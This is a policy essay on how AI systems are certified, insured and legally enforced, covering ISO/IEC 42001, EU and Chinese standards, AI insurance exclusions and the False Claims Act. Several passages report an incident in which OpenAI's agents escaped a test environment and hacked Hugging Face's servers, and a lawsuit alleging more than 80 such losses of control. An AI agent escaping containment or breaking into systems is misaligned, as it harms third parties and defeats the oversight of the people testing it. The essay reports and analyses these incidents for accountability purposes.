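Suppose Ostrey earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells its agent to the hospital, which receives 2,000 forms a day. Ostrey set a target of 99% accuracy, and the agent scored 99.2% in testing. The certifier can confirm that Ostrey chose a target, ran the test, kept the results and put someone in charge of errors. But the agent will misfile about 16 forms a day, and one of them may record a penicillin allergy. The certifier can't determine from the standard whether 16 is too many. If the developer updates the underlying model a month after the certifier's visit, the number could double long before the next visit.

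OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise service had held FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for less than three months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through the same service in early August, weeks after one of them had taken part in the autonomous attack.

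The attack does not mean that the authorisation was wrong. It started in a cybersecurity evaluation, not in ChatGPT Enterprise, and FedRAMP had assessed how well the service protects government data. But the authorisation applies to the service, and the company can put a new model in it. An official who takes "FedRAMP certified" to mean that the model behaves well has misread the certificate, much as visitors misread the TRUSTe seal.

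Process standards are still useful because stolen passwords and careless access are common causes of harm, and good records can help a company find out faster why its model failed. A fixed test of behaviour would also go out of date quickly. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, requires both policies and repeated technical tests.

### Europe: a standard that shifts the burden of proof

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. It then checks the result against the Act, as its *General FAQ* describes, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a "harmonised" standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers unless a regulator shows otherwise.

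A company can prove compliance without following the standard, but that takes more work and gives it less certainty. For some biometric systems, a provider can do its own assessment only if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, the kind of organisation that certified PIP's implants.

These advantages are mostly still theoretical, because the standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026). The first, EN 18286, sets requirements for an AI provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC announced it in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on October 14, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC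 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). The others were still in development that month, including those on accuracy and robustness, which have the most to do with how a system behaves.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because of the missing standards. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before many of those rules would have applied. A company that sells high-risk AI in Europe can use the extra time to adopt EN 18286, but no harmonised standard yet specifies how accurate its system must be.

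The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

Harmonised standards can determine who has to prove what, so the way committees write them has become a public concern. On November 27, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

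### China: a test with a pass mark

China tests AI models' output before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A company launching a public chatbot must first file with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The rules did not specify what a safe model was. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, filled the gap with a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks and tells providers to assess themselves against every clause when they file. The main tests of a model's answers have numerical limits:

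- The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- It writes at least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

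A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. It is officially only "recommended", but a provider that needs the filing can hardly ignore it in its assessment. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process.

The Chinese system is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in one sense, because its pass marks mean a company can fail over its model's answers. But the provider writes the questions, so the score depends heavily on how hard it makes them. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models, which makes an easy test riskier for the company. The first group of risks on the test's list is violations of "core socialist values", including material that threatens state power or national unity. Discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers come further down. A model could pass because it avoids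 criticising the government and still give poor medical advice.

A Chinese version of Ostrey might avoid most of this. The 2023 rules do not cover AI that a company uses without offering it to the public, such as an agent that sorts a bank's internal paperwork. If the company launched a public service built on a model whose filing was already complete, it could usually complete a simpler registration with the local authorities. Its business customers could still ask for an ISO certificate.

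## Can insurers make safety controls compulsory?

The bank that asks for Ostrey's ISO certificate also asks for proof of insurance. A certifier that misses a weakness in Ostrey's agent usually loses nothing when the weakness causes harm, whereas an insurer may have to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine the agent and insist on changes, as Hartford did with boilers, but also a reason to refuse to cover AI at all.

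### What an insurer can do

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because they gather detailed information about risks and lose money when they misjudge them. Insurers exert much of their influence through underwriting, which is deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

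| What the insurer does | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses cover | No policy unless a person approves every payment over $10,000 | Ostrey finds an insurer that doesn't ask |
| Excludes AI losses | The policy covers a fire in Ostrey's office but not a mistake by its agent | Ostrey keeps selling the agent and carries the risk itself |
| Charges less for a control | A lower premium if a person approves large payments | The insurer can't tell how much the control helps |
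| Inspects | An engineer tries to trick the agent before the policy starts | Customers prefer an insurer that only sends a form |
| Refuses to pay after a false application | Ostrey claimed that a person approved large payments, but nobody did | The harm has already happened |

For insurers, refusing to pay customers who gave false answers is cheaper than checking every applicant. In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers usually accept the answers on an application and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If the insurer relied on an important false answer, it can rescind the policy, which cancels it from the beginning. The threat of losing cover should make applicants more honest.

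### Insurers start to exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI mistakes under wording written for other risks. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that insurers discovered in their ordinary policies some twenty years ago (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A particular worry is that one fault can produce thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line could pass a whole defective batch before anyone noticed.

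Most American general liability insurers build on Verisk's forms. In January 2026, Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of these, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) if the harm arises out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can "create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would almost certainly include Ostrey's agent.

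If the agent misfiled an allergy and a patient had a severe reaction, Ostrey could not rely on a general liability policy with this exclusion. A claim over money the agent sent from a bank to the wrong account would normally fall under a separate errors and omissions policy, which covers a client's financial losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says that errors and omissions, cyber and directors' policies may still cover some AI losses. A company therefore has to read all its policies together to find out what cover it has lost.

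It is not yet clear how many insurers use Verisk's form. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were filing exclusions with regulators, but that how much they used them would become clear only as customers renewed their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still did not address AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies.

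An AI exclusion gives Ostrey no guidance on how to make its agent safer, and the insurer no longer has a financial reason to find out. The exclusion leads to a safety requirement only if a customer insists on AI cover and an insurer offers to restore that cover in return for certain controls.

### Policies for AI, and a standard to go with them

Some companies sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. If Ostrey promised the hospital 99% accuracy and the agent fell short, this kind of policy could pay the compensation Ostrey owed. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists start-ups that sell AI cover or help insurers to price it, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million in October.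 It plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (Insurance Business, 2026).

AIUC combines insurance with a standard. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, divides the risks of AI agents into six categories: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each category has required and optional items. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that documents alone cannot satisfy the security, safety and reliability parts, because testers must also attack the agent.

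The testers might try to make Ostrey's agent leak patient records, invent a diagnosis or send a payment nobody approved. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its product went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before it obtained insurance. AIUC-1 also requires new tests every quarter, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. Quarterly tests would help when a developer replaces the model soon after a certifier's visit, though Ostrey's agent could still get worse between tests.

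AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited outside auditors collect evidence and write reports. AIUC therefore has a commercial reason to certify many companies. Its founders reply that claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money. How much this discourages lenient testing depends on who pays the claims. Hartford paid for explosions itself, but AIUC's insurance is backed by Lloyd's of London. If the underwriters at Lloyd's pay most of the claims, a lenient test would hurt AIUC mainly by making them reluctant to renew their backing.

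### When is a safer customer worth money?

Suppose Ostrey's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and human approval of large payments would cut this to 1%. The expected yearly loss would fall from $100,000 to $50,000. If the approvals cost Ostrey $30,000 a year, the insurer could cut the premium by $40,000, and Ostrey and the insurer would each be $10,000 a year better off.

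The policy limit, the most an insurer will pay, changes the calculation for very large losses. If a control cuts the yearly chance of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, and the policy limit is *M*, then:

insurer's expected saving = (p − q) × the smaller of L and M

Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and a control would halve that chance. The table compares this catastrophe with the payment error under two policy limits, ignoring deductibles.

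| | Payment error, $5 million limit | Catastrophe, $50 million limit | Catastrophe, $2 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss to everyone | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Insurer's part | $100,000 (100%) | $5,000 (0.5%) | $200,000 (20%) |
| Everyone's saving from the control | $50,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Insurer's saving from the control | $50,000 | $2,500 | $100,000 |

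If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to reward a $30,000 control that would prevent $500,000 of expected damage above that limit. The developer still has its own assets to protect, but an essay in Noema argues that once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, further damage costs the developer nothing.

An insurer could also lose $10 billion from one fault if it sells $50 million policies to 200 companies that all rent the same model. This gives it a strong reason to care about the model, but companies like Ostrey can't repair the model for it, so it's easier for the insurer to exclude AI from its policies.

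### Does insurance make companies safer than they would otherwise be?

The payment example does not prove that it does. Without insurance, a company that could afford the $5 million loss would pay $30,000 for the control anyway, because it would save $50,000. Insurance gives the company less reason to buy the control, an effect economists call moral hazard. The discount only restores a precaution that the insurance had discouraged. Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argue that this is mostly what insurers achieve. In their view, limiting the extra losses that insurance causes is damage control and shouldn't count as regulation.

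The result is different if Ostrey has only $1 million in assets. It can't lose more than it has, so without insurance the control would save it just $10,000 a year, and it would not pay $30,000 for it. An insurer responsible for the full $5 million would still want the control. A company in this position may not buy that much insurance voluntarily, but the bank can require it, and the insurance can then lead the company to adopt a control it would otherwise have skipped.

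Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers can see benefits that individual customers ignore. Their example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have one, it also protects other owners. Insurers often gave a 20% discount to drivers who installed it. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based employers' premiums on past injuries, especially at large firms.

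Competition can weaken this effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites Abraham and Schwarcz's point that if an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price and take the benefit. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group also have a long-term interest in risk continuing, since nobody would insure against a danger that had disappeared. That may discourage them from funding a permanent fix, but an individual insurer still gains from fewer claims this year.

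Trout reviewed the research and found that insurers can improve safety most where companies' own incentives are worst. For frontier AI, this means catastrophic risks, because a company may be racing its rivals and could not pay for the damage. But under today's policy limits, insurers have little to lose from a catastrophe.

### How multi-factor login became a condition of cover

Cyber insurance provides the closest precedent. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also asked for a specific control, multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Tech Newsday's *Cyber Insurers Now Demanding Corporations Have MFA* (2021) reports that by May 2021 several North American insurers were refusing applicants without it.

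Many companies have done what cyber insurers asked. In a survey by Netwrix, which sells security software, about half of the organisations with cyber insurance had added security measures to qualify. Insurers had required 63% to use multi-factor login and 55% to update software promptly. FIR Risk's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* summarises another survey, in which eight out of ten respondents had adopted security practices specifically because underwriters required them.

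These surveys show that insurers can change what companies install, but they did not measure whether attacks became less frequent or less costly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall risk, and give several reasons:

- Victims kept many attacks secret, so insurers had poor data on how often attacks happened and what they cost.
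- Long questionnaires missed important details, such as which systems the extra login step protected.
- Insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.
- Insurers that demanded thorough inspections risked losing customers to less demanding rivals.
- Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the victim was sued.

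Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and agree on requiring multi-factor login and software that detects attacks on individual computers. The two arguments are compatible, because insurers seem to have made a few easily named controls close to compulsory without finding a reliable way to judge a company's overall security.

AI underwriters can't simply reuse the list of controls that cyber insurers require. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, cites Erin Kenneally, whose company provides insurers with evidence about AI risks, as saying that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a product to sell, but a second login step, for example, would not stop an authorised agent from paying the wrong person. Unlike early cyber insurers,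 AI underwriters can cheaply test a system by attacking it before they insure it. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers have the experts to do this well, or that experts agree on which safeguards to require.

### A false answer about login

A 2022 dispute shows what can happen when an insurer relies on an application form. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for a $1 million cyber insurance policy. The manufacturer's chief executive and a person responsible for its security signed a statement that it used multi-factor login for administrators' accounts. The policy started in April, and ransomware hit the company in May.

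After investigating, Travelers alleged that only the firewall had multifactor authentication, not the server that the attackers reached. It sued in July to rescind the policy, arguing that it would never have issued it had it known. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers already knew about an earlier attack, in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's name and password. Travelers had still accepted a signature as proof that the company had fixed the problem.

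In August, the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, leaving the company with no cover for the attack, according to Insurance Journal (2022). No judge decided whether the company's answer was false. The case gave other applicants a reason to answer carefully, and Travelers avoided a claim. But the threat of rescission had not led the company to put the missing protection on the server, which a test before the policy started might have done.

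AI policies can make this problem worse because the victim is often someone other than the policyholder. If Ostrey lied about human approvals and its insurer rescinded the policy, the bank might lose its money and then discover that Ostrey's proof of insurance was worthless. A careful bank would therefore check the approvals itself.

### How frontier developers insure themselves

A frontier developer also needs insurance to sell to big companies. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies "practically a prerequisite" for this. In 2025, brokers still expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen up to then, such as false answers and copyright claims. But for catastrophes, Trout considers it almost certain that developers' policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim.

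More cover is expensive or unavailable. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit per year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. A $300 million catastrophe policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy much above $500 million. In January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic already could not buy enough cover, because insurers balked at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies.

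Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive can be a sensible way to manage money, but it is poorly suited to enforcing safety. If it charges the parent more for taking a risk, the money stays within the group, and the parent can overrule it. Captives also let the largest companies avoid any demand an outside insurer might make, while a smaller developer has to accept the insurer's terms or go uninsured.

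### Should the law require developers to buy cover?

California's S.B. 53 does not require developers to carry insurance. Trout thinks a law should, but warns that it would achieve little if it covered many AI companies, required only about $100 million of coverage and allowed captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). The largest developers would then insure themselves, and other insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could.

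Trout prefers a law that requires the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes and bars them from using captive insurers. In the example above, a $2 billion limit raises the insurer's expected saving from $2,500 to $100,000, enough to justify a $30,000 control. That saving would still not justify a $300,000 control, even though the control would prevent $500,000 of expected damage.

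Since ordinary insurers would not sell such large policies, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government could make the insurance industry share the risk through a joint company. American nuclear plants use both arrangements. The joint company, American Nuclear Insurers, employs engineers who inspect plants and help set premiums. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000 years.

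AI may be harder to judge than nuclear power, because a reactor design can stay in use for decades while a model may be obsolete in months. A mutual with only a few members also could not spread the losses from a catastrophe very widely, and its members would have to show their rivals how they secure and test their models. Trout, who works for AIUC but did this research before joining it, acknowledges that a single insurer for the whole industry might save money by keeping everyone's standards low, since courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. To counter this, Trout would make developers pay for certain catastrophes even if they were careful. Weil and Arnold (2025) likewise argue that insurance will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law first makes them liable.

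Schwarcz and Wolff would begin with compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, which Trout also supports. They point out that governments expected insurers to gather reliable data on cyberattacks for two decades, but insurers could not do so while their customers were free to keep attacks secret.

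## Who enforces these rules, and with what penalties?

An insurer that catches Ostrey in a false answer can refuse to pay, but it can't fine the company or make it repair its agent. Officials and courts have those powers. Most of the laws they use are older than AI and apply when a company breaks a contract, lies or hurts someone. A company that has promised little and injured nobody can take large risks without breaking these laws.

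### Losing the contract

A federal contracting officer needs less proof than any other enforcer, because federal contracts normally let the officer end the work "for convenience", without accusing the contractor of wrongdoing. The government must then pay for work already done and some of the cost of shutting it down. To terminate for default, the officer must show that the contractor missed a delivery or broke a significant term, and usually has to allow time to fix the problem first. The contractor may then owe the extra cost of a replacement. Other agencies will see the default termination when they check the contractor's record before awarding contracts.

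A different official decides whether to debar a company, which shuts it out of new contracts across the executive branch. Debarment requires a conviction, a civil judgment, or evidence that serious misconduct more likely than not occurred, and it generally lasts up to three years. The official's job is to protect the government, so a company that has removed the people responsible and fixed its controls may avoid debarment.

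### False claims for federal money

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to deal with suppliers who were cheating the Union army. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring the truth, so an executive can't safely sign a security form unread. The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means capable of influencing the decision to pay. The government doesn't have to show that hackers got in or that anyone was hurt. If *D* is the government's loss, *n* the number of false claims and *P* the penalty for each (at least about $14,000), the company owes:

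3D + nP

Many cases start with an employee. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered (Warner Norcross + Judd, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Constitutional Challenge to the False Claims Act's Whistleblower Provisions*, 2026). They normally receive 15% to 25% if the Justice Department joins the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

The department's cybersecurity cases are the best guide to how the Act might apply to AI safety paperwork. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, scored its own security at a perfect 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company settled for $507,144 in June 2026 without a finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

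Honeywell Aerospace paid $2,042,518.80 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). Of that, $972,628 was restitution, so the company paid a little over twice the restitution instead of triple. According to GRC Report, one of Honeywell's networks allegedly fell short of a defence contract's security terms between 2020 and 2023. The former employee who brought the case will get $375,823. At Georgia Tech, two former members of the cybersecurity team shared $201,250 of an $875,000 settlement. The government had alleged that the university based its security score on a "fictitious" computer environment, according to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags*.

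A company that buys a business may have to pay for statements the business made before the sale. The U.S. Department of Justice settled with Raytheon for $8.4 million and also reached terms with Nightwing, which had acquired the business after the alleged violations. The private equity firm Gallant and its defence contractor, Aero Turbine, settled together for $1.75 million, and the department gave both credit for cooperating. Investors in AI vendors therefore have a reason to check what those vendors told the government.

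Individuals can face criminal charges too. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced the indictment of a former manager at a Virginia contractor for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security. Wilson Sonsini adds that she allegedly told others to hide the system's true state during tests. An AI company that showed its auditors a doctored system could face similar charges if the audit was for a federal contract.

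In September 2026, a federal appeals court reversed a Florida ruling that whistleblower suits were unconstitutional. Other constitutional arguments against the suits are still pending in that case and in two other appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If courts struck down these suits, the government would lose a major source of inside information.

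### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false claims that companies make to customers in general. It can open a case after a complaint or a news story, or on its own initiative. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but it does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

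A company that sincerely promises to test every model for four weeks and later changes its mind isn't necessarily being deceptive. But if the promise stays on its website after the testing stops, customers will take it as a description of the company's current practice. This gives the White House accord a little legal force. The accord alone gives nobody grounds to sue a company that has no auditor on December 31, but a company that falsely announced it had hired one would be misstating a fact.

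DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes several recent cases:

- Cox Media Group agreed to pay $880,000, and two marketing firms $25,000 each, over an "AI-powered" service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices. The FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists.
- FBA Machine allegedly used false promises about AI-powered online shops to take more than $15 million from customers. It accepted a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because it could not pay.
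- Air AI accepted an $18 million judgment over claims about how much its customers would earn. Its operators will actually pay $50,000, according to CFO Dive.
- Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, accepted an order to stop making false or unsupported claims.

In all four cases, the product allegedly did not do what the seller claimed. The FTC's action against TRUSTe over skipped yearly reviews is closer to a case about a false AI audit claim.

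The FTC often struggles to recover money because a 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped it from using its main power to seek refunds directly in federal court. DLA Piper (2026) explains that without the Cox settlement, the FTC would have needed an administrative order and then a second lawsuit. An order is still a threat, because each later violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and don't need the FTC's permission. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up to a large sum if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

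### Two suits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on September 29, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16.

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone's computer system without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is likely to be difficult because OpenAI says it did not intend the attack. LASST may also have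 to show that it has the right to sue, because the computer crime law mainly gives that right to the owners of the affected systems and data. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two other duties, one under the unfair competition law and one under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community as a whole. Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

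Bonta wants civil penalties, a court order changing how OpenAI operates, and any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but its title page does not cite S.B. 53, the law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A nuisance claim may suit Bonta better because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, and a court can order the company to remove the danger. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. Three companies paid $305 million in 2019 to end a California nuisance case over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw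 out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids.

### Investors

An investor can sue over a false safety claim under the main federal rule against securities fraud. The investor must show that the claim was important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result. The rule also applies to private share sales, so it protects funds that invest in companies like Ostrey. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a false statement in its registration document without proving that the company knew it was false.

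Damages depend on the investor's loss, so shareholders have little to claim if the share price doesn't fall when a dangerous lapse comes to light. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act even if no investor has lost money. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

### Negligence and the missing radios

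People who never bought anything from an AI company can sue it for negligence, but usually only after they have been harmed. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the standard of care, and caused the harm. The usual remedy is compensation. Courts generally limit these claims to physical injury and property damage, so a bank whose money went to the wrong account would normally have to sue under its contract.

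The 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper* is the classic authority on whether a company can defend itself by pointing to what its competitors do. In March 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia when a storm sank two of them. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied receivers at the time, so the owner could plausibly argue that it had followed industry practice.

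Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but pointed out that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. An AI company can therefore use industry practice as evidence that it was careful, but that evidence doesn't settle the case. A company that did less than its rivals will find it harder to defend its conduct.

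In a 1947 case, Hand suggested a way to judge a missing precaution. If *B* is its cost, *p* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, leaving it out is careless when:

B < pL

When a precaution reduces the probability of harm but doesn't eliminate it, *p* is the size of the reduction. Suppose a second check on allergy records, like the payment approvals Ostrey's insurer wanted, would cost $30,000 a year and prevent $50,000 of expected harm. Omitting the check would look careless even if none of Ostrey's competitors did it.

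Radio receivers were cheap, easy to buy and obviously useful, and basic red-teaming of an AI agent is fairly similar. Having outside assessors work inside the company for months is expensive, and few people can do the work, so a court would be less likely to blame a developer for not doing it. The injured person must also show that the precaution would have helped. For example, if the injury resulted from a misfiled allergy, an audit limited to biological weapons would not have found the error.

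### Colorado removes a safe harbour

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, companies cannot be sure how much care is enough until a court decides. A safe harbour like Ohio's reduces this uncertainty by naming a standard in advance. But it may also protect a company that follows the standard on paper while its product is unsafe.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* describes two protections for companies. The first was a presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general could rebut with evidence. The second was a complete defence for a company that found and fixed a violation through user feedback, red-teaming or an internal review. To use this defence, the company also had to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework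 and ISO/IEC 42001, or a recognised equivalent, according to IRMI.

The defence never took effect, because the legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before its June 30 start date. The new version applies from January 2027 and drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the safe harbours. Companies must instead tell people when AI influences an important decision and offer them a human review if the outcome is bad. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

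Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. A company can tell whether it sent a notice more easily than whether it took reasonable care. But the repeal removed a legal reward for using NIST's framework. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties, whether or not it has used the framework. Other states may still reward its use. Texas, for example, included a similar defence in an AI law it passed in 2025.

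### A false claim about an audit

Suppose Ostrey tells its customers, its investors and visitors to its website that an outside firm has completed a safety audit of its agent, but the auditor stopped halfway because Ostrey would not hand over its logs. The federal agency had made the audit a condition of payment and has paid twelve monthly invoices. If a court decides that the agency overpaid by $100,000 in total, Ostrey owes three times that sum plus a penalty of about $14,000 for each invoice, or roughly $468,000 altogether. An engineer who reported the lie could receive between $70,000 and $117,000 if the Justice Department joined the case.

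| Who could act | What they would have to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Nothing, to end the contract for convenience; a serious breach, for default | Ostrey loses the contract and perhaps its eligibility for others |
| Justice Department or whistleblower | Ostrey knew or was reckless, and the audit mattered to payment | About $468,000 |
| FTC | The website was likely to mislead customers | An order; refunds only by a slower route |
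| State attorney general | Much the same, under state law | An order, and penalties for each violation |
| Investor | Ostrey knew or was reckless; the investor relied on the claim and lost money | Damages |
| Bank | Its contract promised a completed audit | Cancellation, and damages up to any limit in the contract |
| Insurer | Ostrey gave the same false answer on its application | The insurer cancels the policy |
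| Injured patient | Carelessness caused the injury | Compensation |

A patient whose records the agent handled correctly could do nothing about the lie. CAISI tests models but can't fine companies, and California could not use S.B. 53 against a company as small as Ostrey.

The government recently settled a very similar case. AiNET, a data-centre company in Maryland, won a contract with the SEC using letters that said an outside body, Uptime Council, had given its building the highest rating. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements* alleges that AiNET's chief executive created Uptime Council and drafted the letters himself. The SEC paid about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018, and had trouble with the building's security, cooling and power.

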